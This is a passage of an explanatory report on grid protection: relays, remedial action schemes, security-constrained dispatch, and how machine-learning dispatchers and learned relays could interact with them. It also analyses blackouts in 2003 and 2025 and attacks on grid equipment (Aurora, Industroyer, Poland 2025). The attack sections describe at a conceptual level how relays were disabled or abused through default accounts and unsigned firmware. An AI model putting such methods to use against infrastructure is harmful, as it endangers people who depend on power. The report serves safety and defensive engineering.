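The study would also have to count every activation of a SIF, including those that did not stop the plant, and separate real demands from false trips caused by faulty equipment. Periods when people had switched the AI off need care. During the 35-day trial at ENEOS, several operators telephoned to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. If the AI makes a mistake and an operator switches it off, a trip ten minutes later should still count against the AI.

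On a single unit, engineers could randomly assign some weeks to the AI and others to conventional control. This would remove most differences in equipment and staff, and weather and feedstock would be similar under both controllers. Many plants already store their measurements, alarms and trips automatically, so a company that owns several similar units could begin with its existing records.

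## How protective relays and remedial action schemes work beneath automated dispatch

Shutting down a chemical plant usually makes it safer. On a power grid, opening a breaker protects one line or generator, but the power it was carrying shifts at once to other equipment, which may be near its own limit. The process-plant model of protection therefore suits single pieces of equipment better than the grid as a whole. This matters for AI because dispatch, which sets how much each generator produces, also determines how heavily loaded the other equipment is when a breaker opens.

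### Four ways to detect a fault

A protective relay measures current, voltage or both. When a measurement crosses a limit, the relay sends power to a coil that opens a breaker. *Relays* (2025) describes the main types. It is a training course from PJM, the company that runs the grid in all or part of 13 US states.

An overcurrent relay trips when too much current flows, and trips sooner when the excess is larger. In an example from PJM (2019), the relay starts timing when the current reaches 300 amps. It opens the breaker after 3 seconds at 500 amps, or after 1 second at 1,000 amps.

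Long transmission lines often have distance relays, which divide voltage by current to get an impedance in ohms. A short circuit lowers the measured impedance because the current no longer passes through the customers' load. Suppose a 345-kilovolt line has an impedance of 40 ohms and carries 600 megawatts (MW). The relay measures about 198 ohms in normal operation, but only 20 if a fault occurs halfway along the line. In PJM's course, the fastest zone covers about 90 per cent of the line, here 36 ohms. Beyond that, the relay cannot reliably tell a fault on the line from one just past its far end. A second zone covers the whole line with some margin and trips after a delay.

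A differential relay compares the current entering a piece of equipment with the current leaving it. If 800 amps enter a transformer winding and 795 leave, measurement error probably explains the difference. If only 500 leave, 300 amps are escaping through a fault. A relay set to trip when the difference exceeds 100 amps would trip only in the second case, generally within one cycle, or a sixtieth of a second.

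Under-frequency relays deal with a shortage of generation. When demand exceeds supply, generators slow down and the frequency falls below 60 hertz (Hz). PJM's members must be able to shed 25 to 30 per cent of their peak load automatically, in steps of 5 or 10 per cent. Suppose the first step disconnects 10 per cent of the load at 59.3 Hz. If an area suddenly loses a fraction $\Delta P$ of its supply, the frequency at first falls at about

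$$\frac{60\,\Delta P}{2H}\ \text{Hz per second},$$

where $H$ is the energy stored in the spinning machines, expressed as seconds of full output. With a 10 per cent shortage and $H$ at 4 seconds, the frequency falls by 0.75 Hz a second and reaches the relay's setting in about 0.9 seconds.

### Delays, backup and loss of power

Several relays usually measure the same fault, so engineers use delays to make the breaker nearest the fault open first. A lesson from the science-video publisher JoVE describes three breakers along one line, with a load after each. The delays differ by 0.2 to 0.5 seconds, which allows for measurement errors and the irregular current at the start of a fault. With a difference of 0.3 seconds, the third breaker might open after 0.2 seconds, the second after 0.5 and the first after 0.8. A fault beyond the third breaker then cuts off only the last load. If the third breaker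 sticks, the second opens 0.3 seconds later and two loads lose power.

Backup protection exists for such failures. PJM's *Protective Relaying Philosophy and Design Guidelines* (2018) recommends that a fault still be disconnected if any single relay, current transformer, breaker or communication channel fails. It also suggests physically separating primary and backup schemes and using different types of relay, much as IEC 61511 encourages independence in a plant. Layer of protection analysis (LOPA) multiplies probabilities, but a design meets PJM's rule if it survives any single failure, no matter how often it has to act.

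Relays also fail differently from most safety instrumented systems (SISs). A typical SIS trips when it loses power, but a relay needs a substation battery to open its breaker. If the battery dies or a control wire breaks, the breaker stays closed and the relay can't open it. Having the substation disconnect itself whenever its battery failed would be worse, because losing several healthy lines at once can endanger the grid. Engineers instead use lamps and alarms to show whether the trip circuit is intact.

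For some communication links, they make the opposite choice. In a blocking scheme, the relay at one end of a line trips unless the far end signals that the fault is elsewhere. If the link fails, the relay still clears faults on its own line, but it may also disconnect it for a fault on a neighbouring line.

### A remedial action scheme from arming to trip

A relay that protects one line can trip it but cannot correct the effect on the rest of the grid. Remedial action schemes (RASs) do this for events that planners have studied in advance. The Jim Bridger coal plant in Wyoming depends on one. The plant has four 530-megawatt units and sends most of its power west over three 345-kilovolt lines.

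*PacifiCorp's Jim Bridger RAS* (Miller, Schloss and colleagues, 2009) describes how a remedial action scheme keeps a power plant's generators in step with the grid. During a fault near the plant, the voltage drops and the generators can't deliver their power, but steam keeps driving the turbines, so they speed up. Breakers then disconnect the faulted line, which weakens the plant's connection to the grid. If the plant was producing too much power, its generators will fall out of step with the rest of the system unless the scheme disconnects one or two of them.

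It works out what to do before any fault occurs. Shah, Hines and colleagues (2021), in *Upgrading PacifiCorp's Jim Bridger RAS to Include Wind Generation*, describe a version that calculates up to 64 arming levels every 200 milliseconds. An arming level is the flow above which the scheme must shed generation if a particular fault occurs. It depends on the season, the flows on several paths and the lines already out of service. The amount to shed is

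$$G = K(F-A)-X,$$

where $F$ is the flow west, $A$ is the arming level, $K$ is a coefficient that usually equals 1, and $X$ is any generation the scheme has dropped in the last five seconds. If 2,200 MW is flowing west and the arming level for a fault is 1,900 MW, the scheme prepares to shed 300 MW.

If that fault happens, the line relays detect it in about 16 milliseconds, the scheme takes 20 to respond, and the generator's breaker takes 25 to open. The total, 61 milliseconds, is within the limit of five cycles (83 milliseconds) for the most severe faults. No operator could act in that time. For a fault to ground on a single conductor, the scheme is designed to wait longer, because such a fault can spread to other conductors and an early response might trip more generators than necessary.

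Two separate systems run the scheme, each with three controllers that vote. This redundancy meant that when a generator's output was close to a threshold, the two systems could choose different generators and trip both. The designers therefore added two supervisory processors that compare the systems' planned actions and let only one system act if those actions differ.

The scheme also depends on information from the control side. When PacifiCorp added wind farms to it, engineers introduced an "effectiveness factor", because tripping 1 MW of distant wind power helps less than tripping 1 MW at the plant. Operators can enter this factor through the grid's ordinary control system. If they enter 1.25, two wind farms producing a total of 377 MW count as 302 MW, enough for the 300 MW in the example. But if the true factor is 1.5, tripping them is equivalent to tripping only 251 MW at the plant,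 and the scheme sheds too little. An SIS designer would try hard to keep such an input out of the trip logic.

### Protection that permits a higher output

If the Jim Bridger scheme is completely lost, the plant has to cut its output from over 2,200 MW to 1,300 MW. The scheme therefore lets the owners sell roughly 900 MW that the lines could not otherwise carry safely. *Wide Area Special Protection* describes another scheme, in which a 120 MW generator upgrade required automatic shedding of 120 MW of load if two units failed. WECC, which oversees reliability in the western grid, says such schemes have become more common because they are usually cheaper and quicker to build than new lines or power stations.

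An owner who relies on a RAS in this way has used up margin before any AI is involved. Dispatch determines how often the scheme has to act. Miller and colleagues report an average of 0.8 faults a week on the lines around Jim Bridger, or about 42 a year. Most require no generator trip because the plant is running below the relevant arming level. If the plant were above that level for 5 per cent of the year, and faults came at random, the scheme would have to act about twice a year. At 30 per cent, it would have to act about twelve times. A scheme that failed once in 1,000 demands would therefore fail about once in 480 years at 5 per cent and once in 80 years at 30 per cent.

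### North American rules on these schemes

North America had 552 remedial action schemes, just over half of them in the west, according to figures from 2016 and earlier in Henneberg and Erwin's *NERC Standard PRC-012-2 Remedial Action Schemes*. NERC, which writes reliability standards for the North American grid, sets the rules for these schemes in PRC-012-2. FERC approved version 2 of the standard for the United States in *Remedial Action Schemes Reliability Standard* (2017). It took effect there in January 2021, according to NSUARB's *NERC Mandatory Standards Subject to Enforcement in NS*, a Nova Scotia list that still names version 2 alongside standards taking effect in 2026.

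NERC's *Remedial Action Schemes* (2023) requires an owner to submit a new or functionally modified scheme to the reliability coordinator, which oversees the wider area and normally has four months to review it. The owner must resolve any reliability problems before switching the scheme on. Planners must re-evaluate each scheme at least every five years, and the owner must test it every six. After the scheme operates, or fails to operate when it should have, the owner has 120 days to analyse what happened.

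The evaluation covers two kinds of error. If one component fails when the scheme needs to act, the grid must still meet the performance requirements for that event. If a faulty component triggers the scheme by mistake, the grid must stay stable, without cascading failures or overloaded equipment. Schemes that can't cause widespread trouble are exempt from both requirements and need a functional test only every twelve years.

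Henneberg and Erwin list "overarming" as one way owners can avoid duplicating every part. An overarmed scheme trips more than it needs to. If it needs to shed 300 MW and signals three 150 MW generators to trip, it will still shed enough if one breaker sticks.

These rules fit learned dispatch poorly in one respect. The definition of a functional modification covers changes to a scheme's hardware, logic, actions, redundancy and the conditions it monitors, but not changes in how the generators around it run. New dispatch software could multiply the demands on a scheme within a month, and the next scheduled evaluation might be almost five years away. Texas RE (2025) gives 1 January 2026 as the date for the first evaluations under version 2, so few owners have been through more than one.

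A learned model that calculated the arming levels would be part of the scheme's logic, and retraining it would probably require a new review. That requirement would be practical for a model that engineers retrain once a year but not for one that learns continuously. PNNL's *Adaptive RAS/SPS System Setting for Improving Grid Reliability and Asset Utilization* describes a method, tested on the Jim Bridger case, of resetting a scheme's coefficients from nearly real-time conditions. More accurate coefficients could avoid unnecessary trips, but reviewers would have to approve the method of choosing settings instead of a fixed set of numbers.

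### No safe state for the whole grid

Suppose three identical lines carry 1,800 MW to a city, 600 MW each, and each can carry 850 MW in an emergency. A fault occurs on one line, and its relay correctly disconnects it. The other two now carry 900 MW each. If they stay overloaded, one may sag into a tree and trip, leaving 1,800 MW on the last line. That line would then trip too, and the city would lose power even though every relay had protected its own equipment.

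Closing the feed valve makes the gas vessel safe, but shutting down a whole grid is itself an accident because hospitals, water pumps and traffic signals lose power, even though the lines can no longer electrocute anyone. A grid is in a safe state when it still serves most customers with the faulty part disconnected, and several arrangements of lines and generators may achieve that.

This also changes the consequences of a false trip, which mostly costs money at a plant but on the grid can remove a line that the rest of the system needs. PJM's guidelines therefore treat dependability (tripping when necessary) and security (not tripping otherwise) as the two parts of reliability.

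### How dispatch keeps room for one failure

Dispatch software deals with the three-line problem in advance. It looks for the cheapest output $g_i$ from each generator that meets demand $d$ and leaves the grid able to survive the loss of any single line or generator, a requirement that engineers call the N-1 rule. For the loss of a line $k$, a simplified version is

$$\min_g \sum_i c_i g_i \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_i g_i=d,\quad |f_\ell|\le F_\ell,\quad |f_\ell+\alpha_{\ell k}f_k|\le E_\ell .$$

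Here $c_i$ is the cost of power from generator $i$, $f_\ell$ is the flow on line $\ell$, and $F_\ell$ and $E_\ell$ are its normal and emergency limits. The factor $\alpha_{\ell k}$ is the share of line $k$'s flow that moves to line $\ell$ if $k$ trips. With three identical lines, this factor is one half, so each line may carry at most 567 MW, for a total of 1,700 MW. The last 100 MW has to come from generators nearer the city, even if their power costs more.

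Grid operators have used security-constrained optimisation to run at calculated limits for decades. The margin is easier to see than in many plants because it is an explicit constraint that the software recalculates as conditions change. But the accuracy of the calculation depends on its list of possible failures and its model of the grid, and it usually assumes that the relays will disconnect the failed line and nothing else.

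### When the rating changes but the relay doesn't

Dynamic line ratings let operators use more of a line's capacity when the weather allows. A conductor may carry the current at which heating and cooling balance at its maximum safe temperature,

$$I_{\max}=\sqrt{\frac{q_c+q_r-q_s}{R}},$$

where $q_c$ and $q_r$ are the heat lost to the air and by radiation, $q_s$ is heat from the sun, and $R$ is the conductor's resistance, all per metre. If wind increases the net cooling by 44 per cent, the line can carry 20 per cent more current. Each line's emergency limit rises from 850 to 1,020 MW, and dispatch can send 2,040 MW to the city instead of 1,700.

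The impedance a distance relay measures falls as power rises at a given voltage, and low voltage reduces it further. The relay's settings don't change with wind conditions. PJM warns operators in its course that the relay, rather than the conductor's temperature, limits some lines.

| After the loss of one line | Fixed rating | Windy-day rating |
|---|---|---|
| Power on each remaining line | 850 MW | 1,020 MW |
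| Impedance at normal voltage | 140 ohms | 117 ohms |
| Impedance if voltage falls to 85 per cent | 101 ohms | 84 ohms |

A backup zone that trips on load at 90 ohms would leave the lines connected when they are loaded to the fixed rating, but could disconnect them when they are loaded to the higher windy-day rating. PJM says such long forward-looking zones are generally no longer used, and engineers can include the relay's limit in the rating. Leaving it out would be a serious mistake, because a conductor takes minutes to overheat, which gives operators time to reduce the flow, while a backup relay may trip within a second or two.

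Dispatch also changes how fast the frequency falls. If it replaces half of the spinning generators with solar farms that don't make up for the lost stored energy, $H$ drops from 4 to 2 seconds. With the same 10 per cent shortage, the frequency then falls to 59.3 Hz in less than half a second.

Switching can upset the order in which relays act. Suppose two lines each feed 500 amps into a fault on a third line beyond a substation. The relay on the third line measures 1,000 amps and, on PJM's example curve, trips in 1 second. A backup relay on one of the feeding lines measures 500 amps and would trip in 2 seconds. If software has opened the other feeding line to relieve congestion, and the backup's current stays about the same, both relays measure about 500 amps. The third line's relay now takes 3 seconds, so the backup trips first and disconnects the whole substation. According to NERC's petition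 for a separate standard, PRC-027-1, the standard is meant to keep protection operating in the intended sequence. A company could let a learned model propose only switching actions that its protection engineers have already checked.

### AI in control rooms in 2025 and 2026

Learned models can forecast demand, screen possible failures or suggest actions. In July 2026, the US Department of Energy announced funding for several grid projects that use such models. POWER Magazine's *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* reports that Hendrik Hamann of Brookhaven National Laboratory said operators analyse only a few of the billions of plausible scenarios. His team trains models on voltages, power and frequency, and he claims these models can be up to a thousand times faster than conventional methods.

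Speed matters most when checking combinations of failures. A grid with 5,000 lines, transformers and generators has 5,000 possible single losses but about 12.5 million possible pairs. A learned model that finds 98 of every 100 dangerous pairs would help an operator who previously studied very few pairs. But using the same model to replace a full check of single losses would make the grid less safe, because it would miss some dangerous losses that operators now catch.

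Utilities mostly use AI for forecasting and monitoring. Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector* reports that Santee Cooper, a South Carolina utility, is working with Google on forecasting, and that New York auditors who reviewed utilities' AI use warned of "growing dependency". Walton (2026) reports in *Machine Learning Curves* that ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, is working with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on machine learning for planning new connections. AZoM's *PNNL Utilizes Neuro-Symbolic AI to Manage Rapid Data Center Loads* describes tools, tested with Amazon, that would help operators respond to storms and attacks. The researchers intend these tools to support human oversight.

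RAND's *AI and the Future of the U.S. Electric Grid* says operators have also begun using AI to isolate faults, which can involve opening switches, but does not say whether a person approves each action. The clearest claim of autonomy comes from Dubai's electricity and water authority, which says it launched an AI controller in 2025 that runs a gas turbine autonomously (Saseendran, 2026, *Dubai's DEWA to deploy world's first AI virtual engineer for power network*). That controller runs equipment at one power station rather than dispatching a grid. There appears to be no public record of a learned model dispatching a large transmission grid without human supervision. Conventional automation, including relays and RASs, has acted without people for decades.

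Several AI systems might also cause problems together that none would cause alone. In thousands of RAND simulations, overall grid performance began to decline as more operators gained AI, and operators without AI struggled to interpret the unexpected actions of those with it. Simulations can't show how large this effect would be on a real grid, but checking each operator's software separately would not reveal it.

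### Machine learning inside the relay

Some researchers want to use machine learning in the trip decision itself. *A Standardized Framework for Machine Learning in Power System Protection* (2026) cites proposals for graph neural networks that represent the grid's layout, a hybrid scheme with deep reinforcement learning, and a model inside distribution relays that classifies and locates faults. The case for these methods is strongest where conventional relays do badly. Solar farms and batteries connect through inverters that limit fault current, so a short circuit may look much like a heavy load. A fallen wire on dry ground may also draw too little current to trip an overcurrent relay. A learned detector could use the shape of the current waveform as well as its size.

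Most work on machine learning for protective relays is still research. *A Scoping Review of Machine Learning Applications in Power System Protection* (2025) describes a gap between validating models in simulation and using them on real grids. A model must decide within milliseconds on the small computer inside a relay, handle noisy measurements, and give engineers some way to understand why the relay tripped. The review found that protection researchers have rarely applied the usual methods for explaining model outputs. Machine learning is easier to introduce outside the trip decision. Kezunovic (2024), for example, explores using it to analyse faults for operators and predict the risk of outages.

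A protective relay must have a very low false-trip rate. A relay that checks for a fault once every cycle makes about 1.9 billion checks a year. If a learned detector were wrong once in a million checks and its errors were independent, it would disconnect a healthy line about five times a day. Yet a test of that detector on 10,000 examples would probably show no errors. Requiring several checks in a row to agree would help, but less than it would if errors were independent, because consecutive checks use much of the same data.

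To be 95 per cent confident that a relay causes fewer than one false trip in 100 years, engineers need about 300 relay-years of service without a false trip. In principle, 300 relays could provide this in a year. But *Characterizing Cross-Relay Generalization Failure in Machine Learning-Based Power System Protection* (2026) examines how detectors fail when they move from one relay to another, where the measurements follow a different pattern. A good record at some substations may therefore be weak evidence of how a detector will perform at others.

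Engineers who combine a learned detector with a conventional relay must decide whether the breaker opens only when both detect a fault or when either does. Suppose that, out of 1,000 faults, the relay misses one and the learned detector misses 20. If both must agree, the pair misses at least 20. If either is enough, the pair misses at most one, but every false alarm from the learned detector disconnects a line.

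A more cautious design would let the learned detector only shorten a delay. When a distance relay's second zone detects a fault, the relay normally waits before tripping, in case the fault is on a neighbouring line. The detector could cancel the wait if it located the fault on the relay's own line. If it missed such a fault, the relay would trip after the usual delay. If it mistook a neighbouring line's fault for one on the relay's own line, it could disconnect a healthy line, but only while there was a fault nearby. With as many faults as the lines around Jim Bridger have, it would have at most about 42 chances a year to make that mistake, instead of 1.9 billion.

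## What attacks and blackouts show about grid protection

Relays can stop a fault, but they can also spread a blackout, as they did in North America in August 2003 and in Spain and Portugal in April 2025. Neither blackout involved an attacker, and neither investigation named AI as a cause. Both cases still matter for dispatch by machine learning, because the relays reacted to conditions that earlier operating decisions had helped to create. An intruder who can reprogram or disable a relay may also keep it from acting at all.

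### The August 2003 blackout

The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) reconstructs how the blackout started in northern Ohio and developed over most of an afternoon.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 13:31 | A generator near Cleveland trips |
| 14:14 | Alarm software in the local utility's control room fails, and the operators do not notice |
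| 15:05 to 15:41 | Three 345-kilovolt lines sag into trees and trip |
| 16:05:57 | The Sammis–Star line trips without a fault |
| 16:10 to 16:13 | Lines and generators trip across the north-eastern United States and Ontario |

The relays on the first three lines tripped correctly, because each line had a real short circuit. The power those lines had carried moved to the remaining lines and overloaded them. On Sammis–Star, a backup distance relay measured high current and low voltage, which looked like a distant fault, and disconnected the line although it was only overloaded. Without the trip, operators would have had minutes to respond before the conductor overheated. NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) treats this trip as the point after which the failure spread beyond Ohio.

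The blackout affected about 50 million people and 61,800 megawatts (MW) of load, according to the Task Force's *Interim Report* (2003). More than 500 generating units shut down. The final report concluded that disconnecting 1,500 MW of customers around Cleveland and Akron before Sammis–Star tripped would have prevented the wider blackout. Those customers made up about 2.4 per cent of the load eventually lost, but no relay in the area was set up to disconnect them.

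NERC later wrote a standard, PRC-023, to stop relays from tripping on heavy load as if it were a fault. Under its most common test, a line relay must not trip at 150 per cent of the line's four-hour current rating, even when the voltage has fallen to 85 per cent of normal. For the 345-kilovolt line in the dispatch example, with an emergency rating of 850 MW, the relay must not trip at any impedance above about 79 ohms (leaving aside the angle between voltage and current). At that reduced voltage, the relay measures 101 ohms when the line carries 850 MW, but only 84 ohms when dispatch loads it to the windy-day rating of 1,020 MW. The relay would still not trip, but its margin above the 79-ohm limit would shrink from 28 per cent to 6 per cent.

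A learned program watching the line flows might have helped in 2003, because the main problem for more than an hour was that nobody in the control room knew how bad things were. It would have needed its own computers, because the servers that ran the utility's alarms also failed, and any program on them would have stopped too.

### Spain and Portugal, 28 April 2025

High voltage caused the Iberian blackout, which took about 90 seconds. Voltage on a grid depends on reactive power, which flows back and forth between equipment without doing useful work. Lightly loaded lines produce reactive power and push the voltage up. Generators and large coils called shunt reactors can absorb it and bring the voltage down. Most Spanish wind and solar plants absorbed it in a fixed proportion to their output, so a solar farm that stopped generating also stopped holding the voltage down.

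Just after noon on 28 April 2025, before the blackout in Spain and Portugal, operators damped two episodes of power swings by cutting exports to France and reconnecting lines. This left the lines more lightly loaded, and the voltage rose. An expert panel of grid operators and regulators published its final report on the blackout in March 2026. The times and losses below come from *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), a briefing by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, and from Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout*.

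| Time | Event | Generation lost |
|---|---|---|
| 12:32:00 to 12:32:57 | Small wind and solar plants disconnect or cut their output | 208 MW |
| 12:32:57 | Overvoltage protection trips a transformer near Granada | 355 MW |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants near Badajoz trip | 727 MW |
| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants trip in five provinces | 928 MW |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe | Cascade under way |
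| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France trip | |
| 12:33:24 | The last link to France trips and the system collapses | All remaining generation |

The first four rows add up to about 2,200 MW. The usual figure of more than 2,500 MW also includes a 317 MW rise in net demand, part of which was probably due to rooftop solar disconnecting. The 2,500 MW is about 8 per cent of the 31,500 MW of load that Digital Substation gives for the two countries.

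A rough formula shows why one trip led to the next. If a plant stops absorbing an amount $\Delta Q$ of reactive power, the voltage $V$ rises by about

$$\Delta V \approx V\,\frac{\Delta Q}{S},$$

where $S$ is the short-circuit capacity, a measure of how firmly the grid holds its voltage at that point. Suppose a 300 MW solar plant absorbs 61 megavars (the unit of reactive power) and $S$ is 5,000 megavolt-amperes. Losing the plant raises a 400-kilovolt (kV) grid by about 5 kV. Spain allowed its grid to reach 435 kV at times, while generators had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on their age. If the grid is at 435 kV and the next plant trips at 440, losing one plant is enough to trip another. Starting from 420 kV, the upper limit in most of Europe, it would take about four.

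The panel recommended that Spain adopt the 420 kV limit, but this alone might not have prevented the first major trip. The Granada transformer connected a 220 kV network to the 400 kV grid, and its relay responded to high voltage on the 220 kV side. The 400 kV side was at 417.9 kV, which was normal even under the stricter limit, so an operator or a program watching only the 400 kV grid would have seen nothing wrong.

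Some of the relays also had the wrong settings. According to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, the panel found overvoltage thresholds below the required level and relays that tripped without a delay to let a brief spike pass. The panel could not establish how many of the trips were wrong. WattClarity's *Final Report released 'Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025'* (2026) quotes the panel's statement that some owners had no fault recordings, so the cause of those trips remains unknown. The Spanish grid operator, Red Eléctrica (2025), called for a review of overvoltage settings to prevent incorrect disconnections. Red Eléctrica has an interest in the question, because finding the generators at fault would reduce the blame on its own voltage control.

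Automatic load shedding worked as designed in both countries and still did not stop the collapse. It corrects a falling frequency but does not lower a high voltage, and it can raise the voltage further by disconnecting equipment that absorbs reactive power. A defence plan that is useless against one kind of failure can still work well against another. In July 2021, when Iberia separated from the rest of Europe for about an hour, some customers lost supply but the system survived without major damage, according to ACER's *Final report on the power system separation of Iberia from Continental Europe* (2022).

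### What dispatch had to do with it

The schedule for 28 April left few conventional generators available to control the voltage. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a US research organisation, reports that there were fewer than on any earlier day in 2025. One unit had become unavailable the evening before. Another replaced it overnight, but according to *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (Gouverneur, 2025), the grid operator's security assessment found no need for a replacement during the day.

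A learned scheduler that minimised cost and had to pass the same assessment would probably have made the same choice. The danger came from the assessment, which did not require enough margin to absorb a fast rise in voltage. The panel's simulations suggest that a larger reserve of reactive power could have prevented the cascade, whereas more spinning mass would not have kept Iberia synchronised with the rest of Europe.

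Some of the remedies involve more automation. At 12:32 only about 58 per cent of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was connected, and operators had to switch in the rest by hand. The panel recommends controlling reactors automatically, which needs no machine learning. It also wants generators to adjust their reactive power in response to the voltage, instead of keeping it in fixed proportion to active power, and to change their output more gradually. Large renewable plants had reduced output by about 500 MW in the minute before the first major trip. A learned trading program that controlled many such plants could cause a similar voltage rise by cutting their output at the same moment, even if it kept every plant within its own limits.

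### How often relays act wrongly

North American utilities must report each misoperation, in which a protection system fails to trip, trips too slowly or trips when it should not. ReliabilityFirst's *2025 RF Misoperation Assessment* (2025) defines the misoperation rate as the number of misoperations divided by all protection operations. In the western grid, WECC counted 53 misoperations among 1,223 operations in the last quarter of 2025, a rate of 4.3 per cent. In a region covering much of the Midwest, the rate was nearly 6 per cent in 2024, the lowest in six years. In *Addressing Misoperations Risk Through Data Quality, Outreach, and Collaboration*, Bernhagen expected a similar rate for 2025. NERC's *2023 State of Reliability* (2023) described a downward trend across the continent.

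These rates are much worse than the probability of failure on demand (PFD) of a process-plant trip, but they include unnecessary trips, which PFD does not. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *NERC MISOPS* found that unnecessary trips were by far the largest category, and that wrong settings were the leading cause of unnecessary trips on lines. If only 5 of the 53 western misoperations were failures to trip, the other 48 were unnecessary trips. That would leave about 1,175 real demands, and the protection would have failed on 0.4 per cent of them, which is within the SIL 2 band.

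When a fault disconnects one line on a grid, a false trip can disconnect a second. The lines around the Jim Bridger power plant have about 42 faults a year. If each fault led to one protection operation, they would have nearly two misoperations a year at the western misoperation rate. In the example of three lines that together can safely carry 1,700 MW to a city, if a fault on one line also caused a false trip on a second, the third would have to carry all 1,700 MW, twice its emergency limit.

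Misoperations are also common in larger disturbances. RTO Insider's *IESO Reliability Compliance Plan Focuses on CIP, Modeling, IBRs* reports that NERC counted 60 transmission events in 2024, of which 34 involved a misoperation, compared with 46 of 70 in 2023. These shares are high partly because a fault that relays clear correctly seldom grows into a reportable event. Still, a learned dispatcher tested only against single losses, with relays that always work correctly, has not been tested on the kind of event that most often causes trouble. NERC (2026) plans a more detailed yearly analysis of misoperations, with the first due by the end of the year.

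### Aurora and the 2016 attack near Kyiv

In March 2007, engineers at Idaho National Laboratory wrecked a 2.25 MW diesel generator by sending commands over a network. In this test, known as Aurora, they altered a protective relay so that it opened the generator's breaker and closed it again when the generator was out of step with the grid. The voltage across an open breaker is

$$\Delta V = 2V\sin(\delta/2),$$

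where $V$ is the voltage on each side and $\delta$ is the angle between the two. It is zero when the two sides are in step and twice the normal voltage when they are half a cycle apart. Closing the breaker then jerks the heavy rotor back towards the grid's rhythm, and a few such shocks destroyed the machine within minutes.

Aurora showed that a relay can damage the equipment it protects, because it controls the breaker. It was a prepared test on one generator, so it doesn't show how easily an attacker could do the same at a working power station. One defence is a separate synchronism-check relay, wired so that the breaker cannot close unless its two sides are synchronised. This protection is much weaker if an intruder can reprogram that relay too.

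On 17 December 2016, attackers opened breakers at a transmission substation near Kyiv and cut off about a fifth of the city's electricity demand. Workers restored power in about an hour by switching equipment by hand. The malware, known as Industroyer or CrashOverride, also contained a component meant to make a type of Siemens protective relay stop responding.

Joe Slowik, then at the security firm Dragos, argued in 2019 that this component was the key to the attack. He thought the attackers expected operators to rush to reclose the breakers, without working screens and unaware that the relays were disabled. Any fault or surge during the restoration could then have damaged equipment and caused a much longer outage. But the component contained a mistake and did not work.

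Slowik's reading explains why the attackers would disable relays after they had already opened the breakers. As with Triton, though, the aim is inferred from the software, and nobody has shown that the plan would have succeeded. Damage would also have required something to go wrong while the relays were down. The attack is strong evidence that intruders consider protection worth attacking, but weaker evidence that they can cause physical destruction by disabling it.

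### The attack on Polish energy sites

On 29 December 2025, during snowstorms and low temperatures, attackers struck at least 30 wind and solar farms in Poland, two combined heat and power plants and a manufacturer. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* from CERT Polska, Poland's national computer emergency team, covers the farms and the larger heat plant. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* adds the smaller plant, which supplies about 50,000 people.

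| Site | What the attackers damaged or changed | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Wind and solar farms | Remote-control units, communication devices, some operator computers, and protection relays in two cases | Grid operators lost remote control; generation continued |
| Larger heat plant | Security software blocked an attempt to erase data | No reported interruption |
| Smaller heat plant | Three programmable controllers, seven serial communication devices, three network switches and a gateway controller | A steam turbine and the water treatment stopped for a short time |

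The attackers put corrupted firmware on many of the farms' remote-control units. Some of these units could check a digital signature before accepting new firmware, but nobody had switched the check on. In the two cases involving relays, the attackers logged in with a default account and deleted files, after which the relays shut down and could not restart. Following the manufacturer's recommended installation steps would have disabled that account.

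The farms kept generating, so their breakers must have stayed closed. Some equipment at the sites with dead relays may therefore have been running with less protection than its designers intended, unless another relay covered it. The farms' output would not have revealed this.

Losing all 30 farms would not have threatened the stability of the Polish grid, according to CERT Polska. Grids carry reserves for losses much larger than one wind farm, and those reserves contained the attack better than any security measure at the farms. They would help less if attackers could use the same passwords at hundreds of sites. CERT Polska reports that the industry commonly reuses accounts and passwords across facilities, and that the attackers seem to have automated part of the destruction.

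The attack on the smaller heat plant shows how a separation between two networks can fail. Distribution companies required a serial link between their systems and each farm's remote-control unit, which made it harder for an intruder at a farm to reach the company. But the farms and the heat plant also had devices on a private mobile network that let them connect to one another, and the attackers used it to move from a wind farm to the heat plant. The plant first blamed the stoppage on a contractor's mistake and began repairs while the attackers were still connected. Petro Rabigh's first Triton trip was similarly mistaken for an equipment fault.

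The attackers did not need AI for any of this. A learned controller adds to the exposure if its owner connects it to the same remote-access equipment or gives it an account that can load firmware. Manufacturing Business Technology's *Poland Energy Sector Cyber Incident Highlights OT and ICS Security Gaps* reports that CISA's advice after the attack was to change default passwords and require installers to do so too. The same requirement should apply to suppliers who install AI systems.

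### Substations and process plants

Grid protection differs from a plant's safety instrumented system (SIS) in ways that affect how much an owner can rely on it beneath a learned controller.

| | Process plant | Substation |
|---|---|---|
| Remote changes to settings or firmware | Possible if the engineering workstation is reachable and the controller accepts changes | Often possible, because many sites are unmanned and engineers connect from elsewhere |
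| Effect when the protective device dies | Usually a trip | The breaker usually stays closed |
| Effect of a trip | Usually safe | Protects the equipment but shifts its load to the rest of the grid |
| Protection without software | Relief valves, rupture discs, hardwired trips | Fuses, surge arresters, electromechanical relays, gas relays on transformers |

The devices in the last row can protect one piece of equipment very well. A fuse melts when the current is too high and needs no battery or signal. A surge arrester conducts a brief voltage spike, such as one from lightning, safely to earth. On a large oil-filled transformer, a gas relay (often called a Buchholz relay) contains floats that move when a fault inside the transformer produces gas or pushes oil through a pipe. Nobody can change the relay's setting over a network, but it needs a working battery and breaker to disconnect the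 transformer, so an attacker can defeat it by disabling either one.

A utility could keep a simple electromechanical overcurrent relay behind each digital one, as a chemical plant might keep an analogue copy of its trip. This would help against an attack that disables digital relays. But the simple relay has to be slower or less sensitive than the digital one to avoid false trips, and it would miss faults whose current is below its threshold. If engineers set that threshold too close to the load current, the relay could also mistake heavy load for a fault, as happened on the Sammis–Star line.

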